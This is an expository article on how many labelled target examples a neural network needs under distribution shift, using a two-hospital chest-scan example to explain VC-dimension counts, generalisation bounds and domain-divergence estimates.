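# How many labelled target examples a neural network needs under distribution shift

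## Source data, target data and what a sample bound says

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is used on. Most guarantees in machine learning assume that training examples and future cases come from the same probability distribution. Under that assumption, a model that does well on enough training examples will probably do well on future cases. When the assumption fails, the obvious remedy is to collect labelled examples from the new setting. Labels cost money, so the practical question is how many are needed and how much the old data can reduce that number.

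Suppose engineers train a neural network on 100,000 chest scans from one hospital, each labelled for whether it shows pneumonia. A second hospital wants to use the network. It has 20,000 unlabelled scans, and its radiologists have time to label only a few hundred. How many should they label?

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on scans from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They scored it by AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it (0.5 is guessing). The AUC was 0.750 on new NIH scans, 0.695 at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 0.725 at a third site in Indiana. The drop in Indiana was small enough to be due to chance.

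A newer test on the same NIH collection gave more mixed results. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a network on 76,491 radiographs and measured its average AUC over several findings. The AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi, perhaps because the Hanoi labels were cleaner. The cut-offs above which the network flags a finding did not transfer well to Stanford. With the cut-offs set at NIH, the network caught 42% of edema cases at NIH but under 1% at Stanford, although it still ranked the Stanford scans fairly well. Re-tuning a cut-off takes some local labels, though presumably far fewer than training a network.

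The loss in performance can be small, large or negative, and part of it may be easy to repair. Some loss is usual. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) cites a systematic review in which 70 of 86 deep learning algorithms did worse on outside data. The size of the loss seems to depend more on the pair of hospitals than on the network. In the cross-dataset tests of *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the choice of training and test collections mattered more than the choice of architecture. An estimate of how many target labels a network needs therefore means little without a named source and target.

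### Domains and counts

A domain is a probability distribution over input-label pairs, here scans and their pneumonia labels. The source domain, here the first hospital, supplies most of the labelled data. The target domain, here the second hospital, is where people will use the model. Labelled and unlabelled examples provide different information, so they are counted separately in each domain, which gives four counts.

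| Symbol | What it counts | In the hospital example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| n_S | labelled source examples | 100,000 |
| N_S | all source examples, labelled or not | 100,000 |
| n_T | labelled target examples | 200, say |
| N_T | all target examples, labelled or not | 20,000 |

Other papers use different letters. For example, *A Unified Analysis of Generalization and Sample Complexity for Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation* (Vural and Karaca, 2025) uses M for the number of labelled examples and N for the number of all examples, labelled or not. It is worth checking which number a paper means, because a method that needs "ten thousand target samples" may not need them labelled, and the second hospital already has that many unlabelled samples.

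The problem has three regimes, depending on n_T. At n_T = 0, the network can learn about labels only from the first hospital's data. With a few target labels, too few to train a decent network alone, training has to use both datasets. With many, the second hospital could train its own network, and the source data can at best reduce the number of target labels it needs and at worst make the network less accurate on its patients, which is called negative transfer. The boundary between "few" and "many" depends on the model and on the accuracy the hospital wants.

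### Two ways for hospitals to differ

Suppose the second hospital sees older patients. In Zech and colleagues' data, the mean age was 47 at NIH and 63 at Mount Sinai. Older chests look different, so the mix of images changes, but the correct diagnosis for a given image may stay the same. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the rule linking input to label does not. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that a predictor trained at one hospital is then equally valid at the other, provided that the model is flexible enough to fit the rule everywhere and the source data cover the kinds of patient the target hospital sees.

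Suppose instead that the two hospitals have similar patients, but their radiologists label scans differently. When they see the same faint shadow, radiologists at the first hospital write "no pneumonia" and those at the second write "pneumonia". The rule linking scans to labels has changed, which is called conditional shift or posterior drift. More scans from the first hospital do not help, because they only give a more exact estimate of the wrong rule, and unlabelled scans from the second do not show what its radiologists would write. Castro and colleagues see no clear fix without assumptions about how the rule changed, and expect that someone may have to relabel part of the data.

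Conditional shift may be the main problem for chest X-rays. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) compared models across several datasets and attributed their poor generalisation to a shift in the labels rather than in the images.

Conditional shift can also arise when all the radiologists agree. Pneumonia appeared in 1.2% of the NIH scans and 34.2% of the Mount Sinai scans. If a scan's appearance is ten times as likely with pneumonia as without it, Bayes' rule gives a probability of pneumonia of about 11% at the NIH rate and about 84% at the Mount Sinai rate, so the best yes-or-no answer changes from no to yes. This kind of shift is milder because a hospital that knows its own pneumonia rate can correct for it by reweighting the source examples.

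Real pairs of hospitals differ in all of these ways at once. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, lists patient demographics, disease subtypes and tissue staining among the differences, and notes that the scanner or the technician can matter even within one hospital. The names for these shifts also vary. Castro and colleagues call the radiologists' disagreement "annotation shift", and match "conditional shift" to a different case, in which the disease itself shows up differently in the body.

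### Reading a guarantee

Theorems on this subject mostly share one form. The learner receives a random sample, trains, and outputs a classifier h from some class H, for instance all networks of a given shape. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

target risk of h ≤ (lowest target risk of any classifier in H) + ε.

Target risk is the expected loss on the target domain, which for yes-or-no labels is the error rate. Excess risk is the gap between a model's target risk and the lowest achievable target risk. The guarantee is that excess risk is at most ε, and the sample complexity is the smallest number of examples for which the guarantee holds.

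Suppose the best network in the class errs on 10% of the second hospital's scans, and ε and δ are both 0.05. If the hospital repeated the sampling and training many times, with fresh scans each time, the trained network would err on at most 15% of scans in at least 95% of the repetitions. δ allows for the chance that a random sample is very unrepresentative, and ε allows for the detail that even a representative sample misses.

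The benchmark, which is the lowest error any network in H can reach, is worth checking before the sample size, because more labels reduce the excess error but not the benchmark's 10%. If the scans are too blurred for any network in H to get below 30%, even a bound with a tiny ε guarantees only an error of about 30%.

An upper bound on sample complexity is a number of examples that is enough for some method to provably meet the guarantee, whatever the distribution, as long as the theorem's assumptions hold. Fewer might be enough, because the bound has to cover the worst case and the proof may overestimate the number needed even then.

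A lower bound is a number of examples below which every method fails on at least one distribution that satisfies the theorem's assumptions. If the lower bound is 500 target labels, nobody can guarantee success with 499 from those assumptions alone. A particular hospital may still need fewer than 500 if it knows more about its data.

To prove that source data reduces the number of target labels needed, an upper bound with source data must be lower than a lower bound without it. Comparing two upper bounds is not enough. If one paper proves that 2,000 target labels suffice with source data, and another proves that 5,000 suffice without it, the source data may not have helped, because 2,000 might also suffice without it. Many bounds also contain an unspecified constant factor. Such a bound shows how the requirement grows as ε shrinks or the network gets bigger, but it doesn't give the actual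 number of labels needed.

### Thresholds on a line

Both kinds of bound depend on how rich the class H is. The simplest class that shows why is one the hospital might use in practice. The hospital freezes the network, which gives each scan a score between 0 and 1, and learns only the cut-off above which to flag a scan. H then contains one classifier for every possible cut-off.

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) analyses this class assuming that some cut-off makes no errors. The learner picks any cut-off that agrees with its labelled scans. Two bands of scores, one just below the perfect cut-off and one just above, each contain a fraction ε of all scans. If the sample has a scan in each band, the learned cut-off lies within the bands and its error is at most ε. The chance that n scans all miss a given band is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The chance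 that they miss at least one of the two is therefore at most 2e^(−εn), which falls to δ once n reaches ln(2/δ)/ε, or 74 labels when ε and δ are both 0.05. Real scores overlap, so no cut-off is perfect, and the true requirement is larger.

There are infinitely many cut-offs, yet 74 labels suffice, so the size of a class can't determine how many labels are needed. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, v, is a better measure. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Cut-offs can give a single scan either label, but if two scans score 0.3 and 0.7, no cut-off flags the first and clears the second, so v = 1. If H instead consists of rules that flag every score inside some interval, it can label two scans in all four ways. With three scans, it can't flag the outer two and clear the middle one, so v = 2.

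A richer class needs more data because the labels a learner has seen place fewer limits on the rest. Suppose a class can label some set of 2,000 scans in every possible way, and a learner has seen the labels of 1,000 of them. Every labelling of the other 1,000 is consistent with those labels, so the learner can only guess. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use this argument to prove a lower bound on error. For any learning method, there is a distribution on which some classifier in the class is perfect, but the one the method chooses from 1,000 labels has at least a 1/7 probability of being wrong on at least 1/8 of cases.

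The VC dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters, as it does for cut-offs and intervals, but not always. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class built on a sine wave that has infinite VC dimension even though its only parameter is the frequency.

A covering number is another measure of richness. It counts the functions needed to approximate every function in a class to a given precision. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Any cut-off then disagrees with the nearest of the ten cut-offs 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 on at most 5% of scans, so those ten cover the class at that precision. An interval has two endpoints, each of which must be placed to within 0.025, so covering all intervals takes up to 20 × 20 = 400 functions. Each further parameter multiplies the count again. Sample bounds contain the logarithm of the covering number, which turns this multiplication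 into addition, so the data needed usually grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Covering numbers also apply to functions with numerical outputs, whereas the basic VC dimension is defined only for yes-or-no labels. Vural and Karaca use covering numbers because the inner layers of networks have numerical outputs.

### Two designs for the network

One way to use both hospitals' scans is domain alignment. The early layers of a network turn each scan into a list of numbers, its features, and a classifier on top turns the features into a diagnosis. Alignment trains the early layers so that features from the two hospitals look alike, in the hope that one classifier then serves both. Vural and Karaca write the quantity to minimise as

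(1 − α) × source loss + α × target loss + β × distance between the two sets of features,

where α is the weight of the target loss and β the weight of alignment. With no target labels, α is zero. The distance term needs no labels at all, so all N_S and N_T scans can feed it.

A common choice for the distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the gap between the average features of the two hospitals' scans. Two datasets can have the same average but differ in spread or shape, so MMD maps the features into a much larger space before averaging them. It does this with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. With a suitable kernel, datasets that differ in spread or shape also have different averages in the larger space.

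The alternative is adversarial training. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, attach a second classifier, called the domain classifier, to the features and train it to predict which hospital a scan came from. During training, each part of a network normally receives a correction that would reduce its error. Ganin and colleagues flip the sign of the domain classifier's correction before it reaches the feature layers, so those layers change in ways that make the hospitals harder to tell apart. Predicting the hospital is easy at the start. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to do this named the right hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai scans.

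Neither version corrects conditional shift, because the features can match perfectly while the same features correspond to different labels in the source and target data. Alignment can also make predictions worse when pneumonia rates differ between the hospitals, because a perfectly aligned network flags the same share of scans at both.

In the other design, pretraining followed by fine-tuning, engineers train the network on the source data alone, then continue training on the n_T labelled target scans. This requires target labels, but the second hospital does not need to have the source data. The engineers also choose how much of the network may change, which affects how many labels they need. Re-tuning one cut-off means choosing from a class with v = 1. To adapt a network from ordinary photographs to NIH radiographs, Chapagai and colleagues trained only the final layer for two rounds, then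 the whole network for twelve. Refitting the final layer of their convolutional network for one finding means setting 1,025 numbers, while retraining the full network means setting millions.

### What "domain adaptation" covers

Authors disagree about whether "domain adaptation" includes problems with labelled target data. Ganin and colleagues include them, calling the problem unsupervised when n_T = 0 and semi-supervised when there are a few target labels, and they count fine-tuning on target labels as supervised domain adaptation. Vural and Karaca use "semi-supervised" for settings where target labels are few or absent, and treat transfer learning as a separate problem in which the source and target tasks differ. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) treats domain adaptation as a branch of transfer learning in which both domains have the same task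 and the target has few or no labels. Read strictly, its definition of "same task" requires the same rule from input to label, which would exclude the example of the disagreeing radiologists.

From here on, domain adaptation means any use of source data to answer the same question on the target domain. The term applies for any n_T, including zero, and whether or not the rule linking scans to labels has changed.

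## How many labels the target domain needs on its own

To judge how much the first hospital's 100,000 scans help, the second hospital needs to know how many labels it would need without them. Learning theory gives this number for the worst case, up to a constant factor. For neural networks, the worst-case number is in the millions or billions, but real networks learn from far fewer labels.

### The standard count

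For a class of classifiers with VC dimension v, the sample complexity is of order

(v + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

for an arbitrary distribution, and of order

(v + ln(1/δ)) / ε

when some classifier in the class makes no errors. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, review the proofs. Each count is both an upper and a lower bound, up to a constant factor. Plain error minimisation, which picks the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the labelled scans, achieves the first count. For the second it can need an extra factor of about ln(1/ε). Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed that factor by taking a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the sample.

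The square comes from noise in the observed error. If a perfect classifier exists, a single mistake rules a candidate out, and a candidate with error above ε makes no mistakes on n labelled examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If even the best candidate errs on 10% of scans, the hospital has to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 15%. On 100 scans, the observed error of a classifier with a true error of 10% typically varies by 3 percentage points either way, and halving that variation takes four times as many scans.

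With ε and δ both at 0.05 and the unknown constants set to 1, the counts are:

| What the hospital trains | v | Labels if a perfect classifier exists | Labels in general |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One cut-off | 1 | 80 | 1,600 |
| A final layer with 1,025 numbers | 1,025 | 21,000 | 410,000 |
| A fully connected network, 4 layers of 512 units | about 4.2 million | 84 million | 1.7 billion |

The 80 in the first row is close to the 74 from the direct calculation for a perfect cut-off. For large classes δ hardly matters, because raising the confidence from 95% to 99.95% has the same effect as adding about 5 to v.

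The smaller count applies to a hospital's scans only if some network in the class labels every scan correctly. It isn't enough for every scan to have a correct label. Ben-David and colleagues study the case in between, where labels are deterministic but no classifier in the class is perfect. The requirement can then fall to roughly 1/ε, but only if any two classifiers in the class disagree on a limited number of inputs. Two networks can disagree on infinitely many inputs, and a 2014 result that the paper builds on shows that the worst-case requirement then still grows as 1/ε².

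### From network size to labels

The last row of the table depends on the VC dimension of a whole network. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) gives bounds on it for networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. With p parameters in L layers, the VC dimension is at most a constant times p·L·log p. Some networks of that size have a VC dimension of at least a constant times p·L·log(p/L), so the upper bound is nearly the best possible.

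The proof of the upper bound works by counting the ways the network can label m fixed scans as its weights vary. There are at most (4emL)^S, where e is 2.718… and S is a weighted count of the parameters. S is the sum, over all layers, of the number of parameters in that layer and all earlier ones. A first-layer weight counts L times, because it affects what every later layer computes, and a final-layer weight counts once. If the network can label the m scans in every possible way, it must produce 2^m labellings, so m is at most S log₂(4emL).

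Now take a fully connected network with L layers of w units, in which every unit receives input from all w units of the layer before. Each layer has about w² weights, so p ≈ L·w², and

S ≈ w² + 2w² + … + L·w² = L(L + 1)w²/2.

The VC dimension and the number of labels that guarantees success therefore both grow as L²w², up to logarithms. Doubling the width quadruples the number of parameters. Doubling the depth only doubles the number of parameters, but it also about doubles the VC dimension per parameter, so either change about quadruples the number of labels needed. Vural and Karaca find the same quadratic growth in their upper bounds for networks trained on two domains.

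For a network with L = 4 layers of width w = 512, p is about 1.05 million and p·L is about 4.2 million, before multiplying by the logarithm and dividing by ε. For these sizes, the explicit inequality of Bartlett and colleagues, which includes the logarithm, gives a VC dimension of at most about 50 million. By comparison, the second hospital has 20,000 scans in total.

The matching lower bound comes from a network designed to store the desired labels in the binary digits of its first-layer weights. The later layers extract the right digit for each input. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network like this. The example proves that no bound stated only in terms of p and L can be much tighter, but it doesn't prove that every fully connected network needs L²w² labels.

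### Networks that fit random labels

When the VC dimension is in the millions, the guarantee is vacuous at realistic sample sizes. With v = 4.2 million and 50,000 labels, setting v/ε² equal to 50,000 gives an ε of about 9, so the guarantee only limits excess error to about 900%.

Real networks do much better with 50,000 labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a convolutional network of the Inception type, with 1.65 million parameters, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. It classified 89% of new images correctly. When they replaced every training label with a random one and trained again, the network still fitted all the training labels, but its accuracy on new images fell to 10%, the same as guessing. A fully connected network with three hidden layers of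 512 units and 1.74 million parameters, close in size to the one in the worked example, also fitted the random labels perfectly.

If a network can fit random labels on 50,000 images, its VC dimension v is presumably at least 50,000. Hanneke quotes an explicit lower bound of (v − 1)/(32ε) labels, valid for ε up to 1/8 and δ up to 1/100. At ε = 0.05 that gives about 31,000 labels, even if some network in the class is perfect. So there are distributions on which such a network needs tens of thousands of labels, and the large worst-case counts are not just due to loose proofs. Natural images with their true labels seem to be much easier than those distributions.

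Rademacher complexity, another measure of richness, has the same problem. It measures how closely the best function in a class can match random ±1 labels on the sample, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Zhang and colleagues expect a value near 1 for the networks they tested, and at that value bounds that contain it guarantee nothing. For example, *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (Lee and Ma, 2025) bounds the target error of a method for covariate shift by a sum with one term that is at least 24 times a Rademacher complexity. The error in that setting cannot exceed 4, so the bound is uninformative unless the complexity is below one sixth.

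*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) uses the random-label experiment to reject the reply that the full VC dimension is the wrong number to use because training only reaches the simpler networks in the class. If the reachable networks were simple, they could not fit random labels, yet the training error on those labels is close to zero. Regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting, does not justify the reply either. Inception still classified 86% of new images correctly when Zhang and colleagues switched off weight decay and random cropping.

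The architecture, size and training settings were the same for true and random labels, so any bound that explains the good result has to depend on the labels. It also has to distinguish between architectures of similar size, since the fully connected network reached only 52–53% on the true labels.

### Norms and margins

Norm-based bounds bring in the labels through the trained weights. A network with small weights cannot change its output much when its input changes slightly, however many weights it has. The margin is the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds the runner-up, and wide margins mean that small changes rarely alter the answer. In a typical bound, the gap between training and test error is proportional to

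(product of the layers' norms) / (margin × √n),

where a layer's norm measures how much it can stretch its input. The number of parameters need not appear at all, and a network fitted to random labels would presumably get a worse bound because it needs larger weights.

Norm-based bounds become very large for deep networks because they multiply together how much each layer can stretch its input. If each layer can stretch its input threefold, 4 layers give a factor of 81 and 18 layers give about 390 million. Training makes this worse, because the usual loss keeps falling as the weights grow. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) computed a recent norm-based bound for ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The network's test error was 5.84%, and the bound was 3.8 × 10²¹%. The paper also cites evidence that such bounds sometimes rank networks in the wrong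 order. This is a more serious fault than being too large, because it rules out using the bounds even to compare networks.

### What current bounds achieve

The best recent guarantees avoid measuring the network's complexity. Bazinet and colleagues train a second network, the surrogate, on a random part of the labelled images and test it on the rest. Whenever the original network is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree. The original's error is therefore at most the surrogate's error plus the rate of disagreement, and measuring that rate takes only unlabelled images. With 99% confidence, this method bounds the error of the same ResNet-18 at 17.4%.

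Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, bring this down further by using the network's own features. They split the training set into five parts and train a network with one part left out. They then predict each left-out image's label as the most common one among its nearest training images in feature space. The bound adds three rates: how often this neighbour rule is wrong, how often it disagrees with the network, and how often that network disagrees with one trained on all five parts. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the measured rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, and the allowance for chance brings the total to 12.4%.

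| Bound | Network and data | Test error | Guaranteed error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norm-based, computed by Bazinet and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 3.8 × 10²¹ % |
| Surrogate, Bazinet and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 17.4% |
| Neighbour rule, Göring and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| Neighbour rule, Göring and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% |
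| Neighbour rule, Göring and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 19.4% | 44.6% |
| Neighbour rule, Göring and colleagues | Small vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 37.1% | 99.3% |

A guaranteed error of at most 12.4% is useful, unlike a bound of 900%, since error cannot exceed 100%. But these bounds rely on held-out examples, much as an ordinary test does. They limit the error of a network that has already been trained on labelled examples, and do not predict how many labels the next network will need.

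The gap between the measured error and its upper bound depends on the number of held-out labels. Göring and colleagues also tested frozen features from DINOv2, a vision model with 304 million parameters, using a fifth of each dataset for evaluation. On the 1,000-class ImageNet validation set, the neighbour rule had an error of 20.9% and a bound of 23.1%. On ImageNet-V2, a newer collection of the same kind, the error was 37.5% and the bound 43.0%. The smaller evaluation sample seems to explain the wider gap, which they attribute to the harder setting. A fifth of ImageNet-V2 is 2,000 images, compared with 10,000 for the ImageNet validation set, and their formula gives a gap of about 5.5 points for 2,000 images regardless of which features are used.

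Göring and colleagues also offer a partial explanation of why real networks need so few labels. They trained networks on house-number images with an added penalty that pushed apart the features of images in the same class. The networks still fitted the training labels almost perfectly, but test accuracy fell towards chance. This suggests that the number of labels a network needs depends on how readily training finds features that group images of the same class together. It is not yet known why ordinary training tends to find such features, and until it is, there is no formula for the number of labels needed.

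### Assuming smoothness instead

All the counts so far compare a network with the best one in a fixed class. Nonparametric statistics instead makes an assumption about the truth, here the function that gives the probability of pneumonia for each scan. Suppose this function has d inputs and smoothness s, which roughly means that its first s derivatives exist and stay bounded. Then the minimax rate, the best worst-case error that any method can guarantee, is

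mean squared error ≈ n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

The exponent can be derived from a simple estimator that divides the input space into cells of side h and fits a polynomial in each. The polynomial misses the true function by about h^s, which contributes about h^(2s) to the squared error. Each cell holds about n·h^d labels, so noise contributes about 1/(n·h^d). Smaller cells reduce the first term and increase the second. The two are equal at h = n^(−1/(2s+d)), which gives the rate above.

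For s = 2, with the constant set to 1, an error of 0.01 (an estimated probability that is typically off by 0.1) requires:

| Inputs d | Exponent | Labels for an error of 0.01 | Factor to halve the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1/2 | 10,000 | 4 |
| 20 | 1/6 | 10¹² | 64 |
| 100 | 1/26 | 10⁵² | 67 million |

Extra smoothness can offset extra inputs. With d = 20 and s = 10, the exponent is again 1/2, and 10,000 labels are enough.

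ReLU networks can reach this rate up to logarithmic factors. *Deep Regression for Repeated Measurements under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Xing and Xu, 2026) proves that these networks attain the minimax rate even in a harder setting with covariate shift and correlated measurements. It also reduces the growth of some constants from exponential in d to polynomial. The exponent can't improve, because the rate is already that of the best possible method.

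A chest scan of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 50,176, and at that dimension the formula rules out learning. Since networks do learn from scans, smoothness can't be the only regularity they use. Scans probably vary along far fewer directions than they have pixels, and a smaller effective d would make the rate much faster. But nobody can reliably estimate the effective d or the s of a diagnostic task from the data, and the number of labels the formula gives is extremely sensitive to both.

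### Scaling from formulas, size from measurement

The formulas are still useful for estimating relative label requirements. Halving the permitted excess error doubles the number of labels needed if a perfect classifier exists and quadruples it otherwise. Training only a final layer instead of the whole network cuts the worst-case requirement by a factor of thousands. A two-domain theorem whose target-label requirement also grows as L²w²/ε² doesn't show that source data change the scaling.

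The dependence on width needs more caution, because the number of labels that guarantees success grows with width, but the number a network actually needs often doesn't. When Göring and colleagues widened a ResNet-18 up to 32-fold with the number of labels fixed, the neighbour rule's error on its features kept falling. Under the L²w² rule, the widest network would have needed about a thousand times as many labels. A smaller bound is therefore not enough reason for a hospital to choose a narrow network.

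The hospital has to measure the absolute number of labels it needs. Suppose it labels 600 scans, trains on 400 and tests on the other 200. If the network gets 20 of the 200 wrong, the exact binomial calculation puts its true error below about 14% with 95% confidence, regardless of how many parameters it has. Repeating the training with 100 and 200 scans gives the start of a learning curve. This curve uses no source data, so it is the baseline for judging what the first hospital's scans add.

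## Measuring the distance between source and target

The first hospital's 100,000 labelled scans give a very precise estimate of a network's error rate there, but the second hospital needs to know the network's error rate on its own scans. The gap between the two rates depends on how different the hospitals are, and a distance between domains limits how large that gap can be.

Suppose for now that radiologists at both hospitals would label any given scan alike. A network is then wrong on a fixed set of possible scans. If 5% of the first hospital's scans and 12% of the second's fall in that set, those are its two error rates, and the difference between them is the difference in the set's probability at the two hospitals. Without target labels nobody knows which set it is, so a bound has to use the largest difference over a family of sets. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain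 Adaptation*, use this argument to choose a distance. The distance is very large if the family includes every possible set, and restricting the family to sets that matter for the classifiers in use gives a smaller distance and a tighter bound.

### From source error to target error

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) measures the distance between source and target using the sets on which two classifiers in the class H disagree. For example, if H contains all cut-offs on a score, the cut-offs 0.3 and 0.7 disagree on the scores between them, so these sets are intervals.

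The bound needs four definitions:

- R_S(h) and R_T(h) are the source error and target error of a classifier h.
- dis_S(h, h′) and dis_T(h, h′) are the fractions of source and target scans on which h and h′ disagree.
- D, the divergence, is twice the largest difference between dis_S(h, h′) and dis_T(h, h′) over all pairs in H. Papers write it as the HΔH-divergence.
- h* is the classifier in H with the lowest sum of source and target error, and λ is that sum, R_S(h*) + R_T(h*).

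The proof takes three steps:

1. If h is wrong on a target scan, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So R_T(h) ≤ R_T(h*) + dis_T(h, h*).
2. By the definition of D, dis_T(h, h*) ≤ dis_S(h, h*) + D/2.
3. If h and h* disagree on a source scan, one of them is wrong. So dis_S(h, h*) ≤ R_S(h) + R_S(h*).

Putting these together gives

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + D/2 + λ.

Suppose the network is wrong on 5% of source scans, D is 0.40 and λ is 0.03. Its target error is then at most 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.28. More source labels can reduce only the first term. Even if they eliminated all source errors, the bound would be 0.23.

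The 28% error guarantee needs no target labels, and how many labels that saves depends on the classifier. Since λ is 0.03, some classifier in H errs on at most 3% of target scans, so training on target labels alone gives the same guarantee once its excess error is at most 0.25. With δ = 0.05 and the unknown constants again set to 1, that takes about 64 labels for a single cut-off and about 16,000 for a final layer with 1,025 parameters.

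Definitions of the divergence differ by a factor of two. *Lecture 2* (Feng and Tian, 2024) leaves out the 2 in its definition of D, so its bound has no ½. A reported divergence of 0.4 therefore adds 0.4 to the bound under this definition and 0.2 under the one that includes the 2.

The bound can also be loose when the domains are identical. Suppose D is zero and the same classifier, with an error of 10%, is best at both hospitals. Then λ is 0.20, and the bound on the target error is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, three times the true value. Mansour and colleagues prove an alternative that replaces λ with the disagreement between the best source classifier and the best target classifier. Here those are the same classifier, so the bound is exactly 0.10. Neither bound is always better. Mansour and colleagues also extend the divergence to other losses, such as squared error, and call the result "discrepancy".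 It can be zero even when the distributions differ. With linear functions and squared error, for instance, it depends only on the averages of the inputs' squares and products.

### Estimating the divergence with a domain classifier

Estimating D takes only unlabelled scans. For m scans from each hospital, Ben-David and colleagues add an allowance for chance to the bound:

4 × √((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m),

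where v is the VC dimension of H. With 20,000 scans from each hospital, this is 0.14 for a single cut-off. For the final layer it is 4.2, which makes the bound useless, since no error exceeds 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 61 million scans from each hospital. For discrepancy, the allowance depends on Rademacher complexity instead, which is no help for networks that can fit random labels.

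In practice, researchers train a classifier to tell the domains apart. Ganin and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Pool unlabelled scans from both hospitals, and label each with its hospital.
2. Split the pool at random into two halves.
3. Train domain classifiers on one half, using a range of settings.
4. Measure the error of each on the other half.
5. Take the lowest error, q, and compute the distance 2(1 − 2q).

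Suppose the pool has 20,000 scans from each hospital, and the best domain classifier misclassifies 8,000 of the 20,000 test scans. Then q is 0.40 and the distance is 2(1 − 0.80) = 0.40, the value of D in the worked example. The distance ranges from 0, when the classifier does no better than guessing, to 2, when it separates the hospitals perfectly.

The formula follows from the definition of distance as a difference in probability. Suppose the domain classifier labels 60% of the second hospital's scans and 40% of the first's as coming from the second hospital. The set of scans with that label then has a probability of 0.60 in the second hospital's domain and 0.40 in the first's. The difference is 0.20, which equals 1 − 2q, and the definition doubles it.

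With 20,000 test scans, chance shifts this distance by only about 0.03. Choosing the lowest of several test errors also raises it slightly, which using a third, untouched part of the pool would avoid. The measured distance is much more precise than the allowance of 4.2 because it covers the difference on only one set. For the same reason, it is a lower limit on D, but the bound needs an upper limit. Ben-David and colleagues give two reasons why D may be larger: a better domain classifier may exist, and the family of disagreement sets is richer than H itself. Finding the best domain classifier is computationally intractable even for linear classifiers.

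The second reason can matter even for cut-offs. Suppose source scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and target scores evenly from 0.25 to 0.75. The best single cut-off for telling the hospitals apart gives a difference of 0.25. But two cut-offs at 0.25 and 0.75 disagree on all target scans and half the source scans, a difference of 0.50. Using a domain classifier from H, we would therefore add only 0.25 to the source error, when the correct term in the bound is 0.50. Letting the domain classifier use intervals fixes this in this example.

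For large networks, the estimate is often close to its maximum. Zech and colleagues' network for identifying the hospital was almost never wrong, which puts the distance near 2 and the bound near or above 100%. Yet their pneumonia network did only moderately worse at Mount Sinai than at NIH. Images contain many traces of the hospital that have little to do with pneumonia, and a flexible class of networks can use any of them to tell the hospitals apart.

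The estimate seems more useful for ranking sources than for guaranteeing a low target error. Ben-David and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews, with clothing reviews as the target. With books or DVDs as the source, the distance alone was well above 0.5, too large for a useful guarantee. But more distant sources led to higher target error.

Ranking by distance breaks down when the features change too. Ganin and colleagues compared raw word counts with features from an autoencoder, a model trained to reconstruct reviews from corrupted copies. The new features made the product types easier to tell apart, so the distance rose. Yet the average accuracy of a linear classifier over twelve source-target pairs also rose, from 76% to 80%, probably because the new features lowered the source error and λ by more than they raised the divergence. Similarly,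 a larger model class can only raise D and lower λ in the bound.

### Why λ needs target labels

Suppose both hospitals have the same mix of scans, and 20% of the scans show a faint shadow. In one scenario, the radiologists agree on every scan, and some classifier mislabels 1.5% of scans at each hospital, so λ is at most 0.03. In another, radiologists at the second hospital give every scan with a faint shadow the opposite label from those at the first. Any classifier is wrong about each such scan at one hospital or the other, so λ is at least 0.20. The source labels and the unlabelled scans are identical in both scenarios, so no calculation based only on them can show which scenario is true.

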